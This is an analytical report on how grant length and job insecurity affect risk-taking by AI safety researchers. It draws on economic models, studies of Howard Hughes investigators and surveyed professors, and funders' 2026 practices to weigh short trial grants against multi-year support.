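Suppose a researcher can do a safe project each year, with a 90% chance of a modest paper worth one point. The alternative is a risky two-year project with a 20% chance of a breakthrough worth 15 points and an 80% chance of producing nothing. If the researcher finishes it and still has funding, they spend the third year on a safe project. The funder renews 90% of grants that have produced a result and 20% of those that haven't.

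| | Safe projects | Risky project first |
|---|---|---|
| **One-year grants** | | |
| Chance of the first renewal | 83% | 20% |
| Expected value over three years | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| **One three-year grant** | | |
| Chance of renewal at the end | 90% | 84% |
| Expected value over three years | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |

With a three-year grant, the risky plan is worth 0.2 × 15 + 0.9 = 3.9 points, compared with 2.7 for three safe projects. With one-year grants, the researcher has no results to show after the first year and has only a one-in-five chance of a second. The chance of a breakthrough so falls from 20% to 4%, which makes the safe projects the better choice for both the field and the researcher.

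The personal cost of choosing the risky project depends on the researcher's fallback option. Daniel would lose $60,000 if he were refused renewal, so his expected loss at the first renewal is $10,200 if he does the safe project and $48,000 if he does the risky one. Ruth would lose only $7,500, so her expected losses are $1,275 and $6,000.

A funder could also encourage risky work by judging unfinished projects on their progress, without making longer grants. In this example, if it renewed 69% of risky projects at the halfway point, the risky plan would be worth as much as the safe one.

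Short grants do less harm when a researcher can find out quickly whether an idea works. Someone who can test a risky idea in three months has nine months of a one-year grant left for something safer. The projects most at risk are those that take longer than the grant to show any sign of success.

### Manso's theory of early failure and late success

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models this choice with someone who works for two periods and can succeed or fail in each. A conventional method has a known chance of success. A new method is less likely to work at first, but a success would show that it is better. The sensible way to explore is to try the new method, keep it if it works and go back to the conventional one if it fails.

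Let *p* be the conventional method's chance of success and *s* the new method's chance after it has succeeded once. Exploring is worthwhile if the new method's initial chance of success is at least:

*p* − *p*(*s* − *p*) / (1 + *s* − *p*)

If *p* is 50% and *s* is 80%, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3/1.3, or about 38%. Someone who works for only one period has no later use for what they learn, so they should try the new method only if its chance of working is at least 50%, the same as the old method's. With three periods the threshold falls to 31% or lower, because a discovery made in the first period can be used in both later periods.

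Manso then adds an employer who decides how to reward the worker. Paying workers for results in each period and dismissing those who fail push them towards the conventional method. The contract that best encourages exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Under this contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. Job security, a long-term commitment from the employer and prompt feedback are also important in the model.

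A funder following this theory would judge a grantee leniently after one year and much more strictly after three or five, rather than supporting them indefinitely whatever they produce. Manso finds that the threat of dismissal can help or hinder exploration, because it discourages both slacking and trying anything new.

In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso found that people explored more when the pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. This supports the theory's account of pay, though a laboratory can't reproduce the prospect of losing one's livelihood.

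### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The strongest evidence on working scientists is a study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical research. Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists the institute appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995 with similar scientists who relied mainly on the NIH for funding.

| | Howard Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant at the time |
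|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | About three years |
| What it funds | A person, who can change direction | A defined project |
| First review | Lenient | As strict as later ones |
| After a refusal | Two more years of reduced funding | Money stops |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Limited |

The institute's practice resembled Manso's recommendation. About 16% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those remaining lost it at the second. A scientist's recent publications predicted the outcome of the second review but not the first.

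The institute chooses its investigators for their promise, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields rather than with average scientists. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records made them likely candidates for an appointment. They also compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment date. After they dropped people with no good counterpart in the other group, 69 investigators and 348 prize winners remained.

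The study's preferred estimate is that an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. The two groups' results were similar for the first three years and diverged only after four or five. If greater job security took as long to affect AI safety research, a funder that checked within the first three years would see no benefit.

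The investigators also published 35% more failures, meaning papers that drew fewer citations, relative to other papers of the same year, than anything they had written before the appointment. This is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it looks, because they published more papers of every sort. In one of the study's comparisons, which treats both outcomes the same way, total output rose by about 26% and failures by about 31%, so the share of papers that failed barely changed. Projects that fail completely often produce no paper and so don't appear in these figures.

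The investigators' choice of topics is better evidence that they became bolder. They worked on newer subjects than the prize winners did, and their later papers had less in common with their earlier ones. They also applied for fewer NIH grants, and reviewers gave their applications worse scores. Azoulay and colleagues think this shows that NIH reviewers discourage exploration, but acknowledge that scientists with other funding may have put less effort into these applications.

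The matching can't rule out that the institute picked people who were about to become bolder anyway. Before their appointments, the investigators averaged 17 papers among the most cited 5%, against 10 for the prize winners. Weighting the sample reduces that difference but can't correct for qualities that only the selection panel could see. The institute also gave its investigators generous research budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists.

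Even if the programme caused the whole effect, the study couldn't show how much was due to longer funding. The investigators also got freedom to change projects, good feedback and transitional support if the institute dropped them. All had tenured or tenure-track university posts, so losing the appointment would not usually have meant losing their job. An independent AI safety researcher with a five-year grant would have the longer funding but might have none of these other advantages.

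### A survey experiment with 4,175 professors

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested grant length separately. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American research universities to imagine receiving a grant. A computer randomly set its size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. The professors then chose the two most important changes it would let them make, from a list of five:

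- pursuing riskier projects;
- working faster;
- pursuing projects less related to their current work;
- making existing projects larger;
- making their work more accurate or reliable.

Just over half of the professors (53%) chose riskier projects, but on average the length of the grant made no clear difference to that choice. Doubling the length did lower the share who chose to work faster, by about 4 percentage points.

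The average combines different responses from professors with tenure, who have a permanent post, and those without it. In one of Myers and Tham's analyses, doubling the length of the grant raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 3 percentage points among tenured professors and lowered it by between 3 and 4 points among the others. Myers and Tham made many comparisons, so the decline may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that longer grants led untenured professors to take more risks.

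In Myers and Tham's experiment, tenure was more closely associated with risk-taking than any realistic change to the grant was. For an average grant, 59% of tenured professors chose riskier projects, compared with 47% of those without tenure. Making a grant 30% longer and 15% smaller, roughly what one NIH programme did, changed the predicted share choosing any given option by only about 1 percentage point across the whole sample. However, Myers and Tham couldn't assign tenure at random, and tenured professors tend to be older and to have better reputations and more resources, any of which could make a failed project easier to bear.

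The professors were also describing what they would do with hypothetical money. Only about 3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, although those who did had similar publication and grant records to those who didn't. Each professor decided what "riskier" meant, and someone whose work was already very risky might have had no reason to choose riskier work. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies science funding, has suggested that the effects may also be small because changing one grant may do little to alter a scientist's overall incentives.

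### The effect of a permanent post

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that academics' published research became more novel and risky after they got tenure. The change was closely tied to the year of tenure, even among people at the same career stage who got it in different years. This makes age an unlikely explanation and supports the idea that a permanent post makes people more willing to take risks.

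But academics also published fewer highly cited papers after tenure, whereas the Howard Hughes investigators published more. One explanation, based on Manso's theory, is that tenure protects people who fail but may do little to reward later success, while the investigators still had to pass a strict second review. Universities also tend to give tenure to people who have just had a few unusually good years, so some decline would be likely even if tenure had no effect.

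### What this means for people on grants

Most independent researchers and staff at small nonprofits have nothing like tenure, so the survey gives some reason to doubt that longer grants alone would lead them to take more risks. Myers has explained the result for untenured professors by saying that someone whose contract comes up for renewal every year or two has to show results in that time, whether the grant lasts five years or ten. An AI safety researcher with a three-year grant at a nonprofit that has one year of money left is in a similar position.

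An independent researcher has no employer to satisfy during a grant, so a longer grant would postpone the only formal review they face. Grant length could therefore matter more to them than to an untenured professor. It would matter less if they expected to look for a job when the grant ended, because a hiring committee would want to see papers regardless of who funded the work.

Myers and Tham's survey varied grant size and length separately, so a longer grant gave a professor more time to spend the same money. On average, the professors would give up only about $57,000 of a grant of roughly $780,000 for an extra year to spend it. They could place little value on extra time because grants paid only about 16% of their salaries. Someone who lives on $90,000 a year would gain nothing from having a second year to spend a $90,000 grant. A longer grant would help that person only if the funder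 also paid for the extra year, which would make it more like a longer employment contract than like the longer grants in the survey.

The Canadian and French studies of entrepreneurs can't settle the question, since they didn't look at how bold the new businesses were.

### Does the field select people who work on easy problems?

Short grants could shift a field towards low-risk work even if no individual changed projects. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that alignment research has come to favour easy problems over those that matter for humanity's survival. Wentworth compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

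Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when humans can't check its answers. After a few months, she understands why the problem is hard, realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge the truth. He soon has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, though the importance of his work is hard to measure.

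Repeated renewals could make this kind of selection strong. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones, and funders renew 40% of grants for hard problems and 80% of grants for easy ones. After three renewals, about 3 people remain on hard problems and 26 on easy ones, so 89% of those left are doing easy work. With three-year grants and the same renewal rates, there would be only one renewal in the same period. About 20 people would remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones, so 67% would be doing easy work.

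However, Wentworth's story depends only partly on funding. Alice stops because she has made no progress, though Wentworth mentions that her project could also have ended because funders withdrew support. A longer grant might only have let her go on failing. If she had no realistic chance of solving the problem, she was right to move on. A very hard problem is worth the risk only for someone with at least a small chance of making progress on it.

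Wentworth also offers an explanation unrelated to money. A third invented researcher, Carol, starts on the hardest part of a problem, can't see how to approach it and almost immediately switches to something easier. She then finds reasons to believe the easier work is useful. Wentworth's main remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who are more likely to see where to start. If that diagnosis is right, giving the field's present researchers more secure jobs would change little.

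Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on easy problems, but says many researchers would disagree and accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob is therefore a plausible account of how selection could work, but there is no data on how many people resemble either of them.

In 2023, one of LTFF's guest fund managers argued more directly that a lack of career stability makes people, especially junior researchers, less able and willing to put important work ahead of safer options. The fund manager thought that gaps in funding and mentorship also discourage people from starting ambitious new research when they could join an existing lab. They had often worried about their own job prospects, and were fairly sure that such worries weighed much more on junior people. This testimony is informed, because the fund manager had both assessed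 grants and worked as a researcher. But it is about choosing a career as much as choosing a project, and it doesn't include a count of how many people chose differently.

### Independent researchers have no boss

There is also a good case that independent researchers take more risks than people with secure jobs. Lab employees' projects have to fit the priorities of their managers and teams, and junior academics may have to satisfy a supervisor and a tenure committee. Wentworth chose an unconventional research agenda while living on grants, and might have struggled to find an employer to fund it. People who give up a salary to work alone are probably also more comfortable with risk than those who keep one.

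The Howard Hughes study gives this argument some support, because one way its investigators differed from NIH grantees was their freedom to drop a failing project. An independent researcher whose funder allows changes of direction has some of the same freedom. Small grants may help too, since professors in Myers and Tham's survey who were offered less money were slightly more likely to choose new directions, while those offered more tended to expand existing projects.

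Researchers who are free to choose a risky project still need money to finish it. No manager would stop Daniel from spending two years on a long shot, but he would have to persuade a funder to renew his grant after the first year. A funder that wants to see results every year has much of the influence a boss would have. Independent researchers may also get little of the feedback that Manso's theory treats as essential. Without it, they can spend a long time on an idea that a good colleague would have told them to abandon.

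Some independent researchers probably take more risks than lab employees, but fewer than they would with longer funding. Comparing the two groups' projects couldn't show how insecurity affects risk-taking, because the groups also differ in temperament, savings and access to equipment.

### How a funder could test the claim

No published study seems to have examined how the length of a grant affects the projects that AI safety researchers choose. A funder could find out by inviting a group of past grantees to propose new work and randomly offering each of them one year of funding or three. Experts who didn't know which offer each person had received would then need to rate how risky the proposals were before the work began, since failed projects often leave no output to count.

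Such an experiment could detect only a large effect. If half of the people offered one-year grants proposed risky work, the funder would need about 770 participants to have a good chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points among those offered three-year grants. That is nearly as many as all the grants LTFF ever made. Detecting a rise of 20 points would take only about 180 participants, but three-year grants for half of them would cost about $24 million at $90,000 a year each.

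## The case for short grants and the case for longer support

Funders could make AI safety jobs more secure by promising money for longer, but most still fund individuals for a year or less. An early grant tests someone the funder barely knows. Most of these grants produce little, and a funder that has promised three years' pay to a weak researcher can't spend that money on a better one.

EA Funds made a similar argument when it launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. It expects most of the fund's grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. A funder who believes this has good reason to give many people small grants and then spend heavily on the few who do well.

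### Ten people for one year or five for three

Suppose a funder has $1.44 million, which pays for 16 years of work at $90,000 a year. It could fund ten people for one year and renew the best three for two more years. Or it could fund five people for three years from the start and use the remaining $90,000 to fund a sixth person for one year.

Suppose also that two in every ten applicants are outstanding and produce 10 points of valuable research a year, while the other eight produce 1 point each. The funder can't tell them apart in advance. An average applicant produces 2.8 points a year, so the longer grants yield about 45 points. The ten trials yield 28 points in their first year, and their output after that depends on how well the funder chooses whom to renew.

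| Quality of the review after one year | Outstanding people renewed | Total output of the trials | Fall in output that would cancel the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 of 2 | 70 points | 36% |
| Finds one of the two | 1 of 2 | 52 points | 14% |
| No better than chance | 0.6 of 2 on average | 45 points | 0% |

If the review is perfect, the trials produce over 50% more than the longer grants. The longer grants would do better only if insecurity reduced the researchers' output by more than 36%, by leading them to choose safer projects and spend time on applications. If the review is no better than chance, the trials have no advantage, and any harm from insecurity makes them worse than the longer grants.

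How well a one-year review works probably depends on the kind of work. A funder can see within a year whether an engineer can build a good test for AI models, but can learn much less in that time about someone developing a theory of agency, particularly if the researcher has to apply for renewal after nine months. Howard Hughes investigators, who had long and flexible funding, began to outperform comparable scientists only after four or five years.

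The trials also have costs that don't appear in the funder's accounts. Seven of the ten people lose their income after a year. If all seven had fallback options as weak as Daniel's, they would lose $420,000 in total, equal to 29% of what the funder spent.

The funder could cover part of this by paying each of the seven for three months after the refusal. That would cost $157,500, about 11% of the budget. Running proportionally fewer trials to pay for it would reduce the output from 70 points to 63 with a perfect review, and from 52 to 47 with the weaker one. Both are above 45, so a funder that trusts its own judgement can afford these payments.

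Some fellowships already work as trials that can be extended. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week programme in London, reported before its early 2026 cohort that 70% of the previous fellows who applied for an extension had received one. The extensions lasted six months at most, and the rate may be high partly because fellows who expected a refusal didn't apply.

### What came of the early grants

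In the 2024 discussion in which Habryka advised people to negotiate longer grants, another participant had urged funders to give money freely to talented young researchers who couldn't yet prove themselves. A former grantee disagreed and called the choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a limited number of pulls has to choose between trying new machines and going back to those that have paid out.

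The former grantee argued that funders had already backed unknown young researchers many times without getting any field-changing research. The grantee thought relatively little had come of LTFF's grants for study and career changes, or of the money many MATS participants received to continue their projects, and concluded that funders should raise the bar for such grants but keep making some. The grantee had no statistics, and felt bad about making the argument after benefiting from the same kind of support.

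Such a record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each grant had a 1% chance of leading to a breakthrough, 100 grants would produce none 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The grantee accepted this in general terms, since nobody had expected a high success rate and so the failures changed the odds only a little.

Early grants may also do more for careers than for research. One person who looked up about 18 recipients of LTFF's early-career grants found at least 14 doing work clearly relevant to AI safety or related problems, and couldn't tell what the other four were doing. The search took under 20 minutes, and someone replied that LTFF's grantees were already unusually persistent and accomplished. The result still fits the former grantee's account, because a year of study can lead to a good job without producing any notable research.

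Coefficient Giving has published four such cases. According to its *Career development and transition funding*, Bryce Cai received three to six months of support to move into technical AI safety, dropped the original plan when an internship came up, and now works full-time at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Cai estimates that the move would otherwise have taken several months longer. A short grant worked well here because Cai needed support only until finding a job. All four cases are successes, though, so they can't show how often such grants fail.

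### Two years of support, judged on thinking

The former grantee's main opponent in the discussion replied that funders had never properly tested grant funding, because most early grants were short and tied to a research plan, which suits people who already know what they want to produce. The opponent proposed at least two years of support for initial exploration, with fewer required outputs and an explicit possibility of continued support.

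Under this proposal, experienced alignment researchers would choose whom to support, and grantmakers would have less say. The researchers would mentor candidates lightly for at least a year and judge how their thinking developed. A good criticism of an existing idea would count as much as a new idea, because ruling out a large set of approaches can be more useful than proposing another approach. Each established researcher might receive five tokens, each funding one person for two years with no further questions.

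At $90,000 a year, five two-year tokens would cost $900,000. Giving five to each of 20 established researchers would support 100 newcomers for $18 million, about as much as Lightcone Commons expected to distribute in its first round. The field's larger donors could therefore afford it. Finding 20 senior people with time to mentor may be harder, given the shortage of supervisors that MATS found.

The proposal also shifts the risk of a bad choice to the funder. A researcher who makes no progress keeps their income for two years, and the funder loses up to $180,000. In exchange, the funder sees two years of work, plus what the mentor learned earlier, before deciding on renewal. If that evidence lets the funder identify one of the two outstanding people instead of choosing no better than chance, the extra time may be worth the money.

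Judging people by their thinking also has risks. Mentors may favour newcomers who agree with them, and someone who knows no established researchers couldn't get a token, whereas strangers can apply through an open application form. The former grantee thought the programme would be great to run, but warned that newcomers who are asked for original ideas waste a lot of effort when they don't yet understand why older approaches failed. The opponent doubted that any such programme would matter much, because they believed alignment was too hard to solve in time.

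### Renewals, deadlines and partial grants

Several of Hepburn's proposals would cost funders much less than an extra year of pay. One is to treat renewals differently from first applications, because a refused renewal feels to the grantee like losing a job. Hepburn doesn't set out a procedure, but the comparison suggests that someone who knows the work should talk to the grantee well before the money ends, explain what would justify another year, and warn them if a refusal is likely. A funder could do all this without approving more renewals.

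Hepburn also recommends that funders either fund a project fully or reject it. A researcher who asks for $90,000 and gets $45,000 has six months to do a year's work, and will soon be applying again. If the project then disappoints, the funder can't tell whether the idea was bad or the grant too small. A funder could reply that half-grants let it test twice as many people. That is reasonable when the applicant can shrink the project to fit the grant, but much less so when a smaller grant only means running out of money halfway through.

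Hepburn suggests funding rounds in which applications and donations both open on day 1 and close on day 90. The funder would then know its budget and all the applicants before making any decision, so it wouldn't need to hold back money in case a better application arrived, or delay an acceptance while hoping for another donation. Applicants would get a decision by a date that Hepburn thinks should be "embarrassingly achievable". Afterwards the funder would publish how much applicants requested and how much it paid, so that rejected applicants could see how far a shortage of money was to blame.

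LTFF once took applications in rounds, and *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records its switch to rolling applications. Habryka defended the rolling system on the grounds that urgent grants can't wait for a round to end. Hepburn accepted that some people need money fast, but wanted separate funds for urgent and ordinary applications, each with its own promise about timing. Applicants to a single fund that handles both can't know whether to expect a short wait or a long one.

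Lightcone Commons tries to offer both dated rounds and quicker grants from individual grantmakers on one platform. In an example from *Lightcone Commons*, a grantmaker pays a project $10,000 before a round. If the project wins money in the round, the first $10,000 repays the grantmaker. If it doesn't, the project keeps the early payment and the loss comes out of the grantmaker's budget, so the payment is a kind of insurance. When a commenter complained about waits of two to five months, Habryka replied that he hoped to move to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, with an average wait of two to three weeks.

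Hepburn also advises applicants to set their own final date and withdraw the next day if they have heard nothing. This ends the uncertainty, but is easy only for people with another way to pay the rent. A deadline that binds the funder helps everyone, including people in Daniel's position.

### Jobs instead of grants

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that independent research was a "band-aid" for a shortage of jobs. In Hobbhahn's experience, almost nobody with a family or an established career would risk living on grants, and women were less willing than men to do so. Many people at technology companies would join a new safety organization but would never go independent. Hobbhahn guessed there were 2 to 20 capable people for every available place, depending on how much training they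 needed.

Hobbhahn acknowledged having no solid method for that estimate and being biased as a founder. The claim that grants put off people with families is more convincing because it matches what mid-career applicants told interviewers and follows from the cost of a gap in income.

Hobbhahn suggested a "starter package" to create more employers. Groups of up to five people would get $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, to cover pay, computing, an office and other costs. Hobbhahn expected little harm even if more than half of the groups failed, since their members could join other organizations and might otherwise not have worked in AI safety.

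People who join a new organization get colleagues, and perhaps insurance and a visa, but if the organization has only a year of funding, so do their jobs. Those jobs become more secure than grants only when the employer has several funders, some reserves and other work to offer.

Grantmakers usually judge one project at a time. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* points out that someone with a badly planned research project may be an excellent entrepreneur or operations manager. The grant process isn't designed to discover this, so the grantmaker just rejects the application. An employer can notice that a poor researcher is good at running events and move them into that work.

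GovAI, which researches AI governance and trains people for the field, offers a 12-month salaried post to people who want to try starting an organization or project (*Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, 2026). Pay is typically £70,000 to £113,500 in London and $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington, and partner funders provide about $150,000 in seed money. GovAI takes no share in what the person builds, helps non-profit founders find a fiscal sponsor, and accepts that the right decision may be not to launch anything.

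If an idea fails during the first year, GovAI and its partners lose money, but the founder keeps their salary. When the year ends, a founder who decides against launching needs a new job, and one who launches has to live on whatever the new organization can raise. The seed money, if still unspent, would pay two people at $90,000 a year for ten months.

| Arrangement | Who pays if the work fails | Who bears the risk when funding ends |
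|---|---|---|
| One-year individual grant | The funder, for a year at most | The researcher, after one year |
| Three-year individual grant | The funder, for up to three years | The researcher, after three years |
| Job at a new organization with one year of money | The funder | All the staff at once |
| Job at an organization with several funders and reserves | The employer, which can move people to other work | The employer first, then the staff |
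| GovAI's entrepreneur-in-residence post | GovAI and its partners, for a year | The founder, from the second year |

A longer commitment moves risk from the worker to an organization. Funders and large employers can usually bear that risk more easily, because a failed project is a small part of their spending but may have been a researcher's only source of income. They will take on less risk if they expect job security to make people complacent or if their own funding is uncertain.

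### Will more money make the work secure?

Donors may soon have far more to give. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimates that the wealth created by leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to donate. Paying 1,000 researchers $90,000 a year for three years would cost $270 million, less than 1% of one year's increase.

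The amount and timing of the money are uncertain. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that wealthy people have historically given away about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, while Ransohoff's estimate assumes about 10%. At the historical rate, $37 billion would fall to roughly $4 billion to $6 billion, and global health, animal welfare and other causes would compete for it. The same contributor thinks the estimate could also be far too low.

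AI safety already has more money than its largest funder can easily spend. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker expected the organization to distribute around $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor that year. The main limit was too few people to assess grants, and hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. The grantmaker said some good organizations still lacked money because they were waiting for renewals that staff would not get to soon. Their employees could therefore face a funding gap even though the funder had plenty of money.

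A shortage of grantmakers is an argument for longer grants. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Spending $30 million on individuals at $90,000 a year each would take 333 one-year grants, more than one every working day, or 111 three-year grants. The recipients of three-year grants would not need another decision for about three years.

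Coefficient Giving has put more effort into creating organizations and expanding its most successful grantees. To free staff for this work, it closed an open call for proposals. A separate call for projects that build the field's capacity, listed in UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, offers both small grants to individuals and multi-year grants to organizations, as well as support between the two. Any new money that reaches workers will therefore come largely as salaries. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

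In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh disagrees that grantmakers' time for assessment is the main limit, and thinks the field is worse at noticing important, overlooked ideas. Full-time grantmakers, in Parikh's view, rarely develop the deep knowledge needed to find them. If so, hiring more grantmakers would speed up renewals but do little to improve the choice of whom to fund.

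The Transformative AI Fund is making small grants despite an expected large increase in funding. It thinks the field lacks organizations able to use large sums, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether someone can try out an idea. It is also limited by its starting budget of about $1 million, which would pay eleven people $90,000 for one year but fewer than four people for three years. EA Funds acknowledges that applicants who can't get money in time may have to choose a PhD or a safer job, and its remedy is to decide faster.

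More money could still help people on short grants by improving their fallback options, even if their chance of renewal stayed the same. Daniel would lose $60,000 if his renewal were refused, because he would need six months to find a job and it would pay less. If more employers made it possible for him to find a job at his old pay within three months, he would lose $22,500.

The benefit depends on the growth lasting. Coefficient Giving described a large increase in its 2026 support for global health charities as a one-off surge, and EA Funds thinks AI safety needs a similar one. Organizations that hire during a surge may not have the money to keep everyone afterwards. A crash in AI company shares could close employers and cut grants at the same time, leaving Daniel with neither a renewal nor another job.

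### Longer schemes for individuals

A few schemes already pay individuals for several years, mostly through universities. One, described in University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, pays postdocs $80,000 a year for up to three years, plus a $10,000 fund for research expenses. Applications for the latest round were due in January 2026, and applicants needed a mentor. But the nonprofit behind it, the Future of Life Institute, took no new applications in autumn 2026. It is pausing its fellowships to reassess them, according to its *Fellowships* page.

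The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes up to $40,000 a year in extra funding for living expenses, for up to three years. Only PhD students whom the foundation ranked in the top 1% of applicants receive it. The foundation also took part in a call for research projects lasting one to two years, the *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, with a deadline in August 2026 and decisions promised for the autumn.

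Outside universities, most of the new offers are short. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for external researchers that runs for less than five months. The MATS Residency lasts longest, at up to two years, but it is only for experienced researchers.

A funder can combine a trial with longer support, as Coefficient Giving did with Cecil Abungu. In early 2020 it paid Abungu, then a specialist in constitutional law, to spend a year on AI governance. In late 2021 it made a second grant towards a PhD at Cambridge. Abungu says that doing the PhD without this grant would have required other paid work. The first grant let the funder see what Abungu could do before it committed for longer, and Cambridge then gave Abungu a place to do research for several years.

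No funder seems to have published results comparing multi-year support with one-year grants for AI safety researchers. The newest schemes are too recent to have produced any, since a three-year award that began in 2026 will still be running in 2028.
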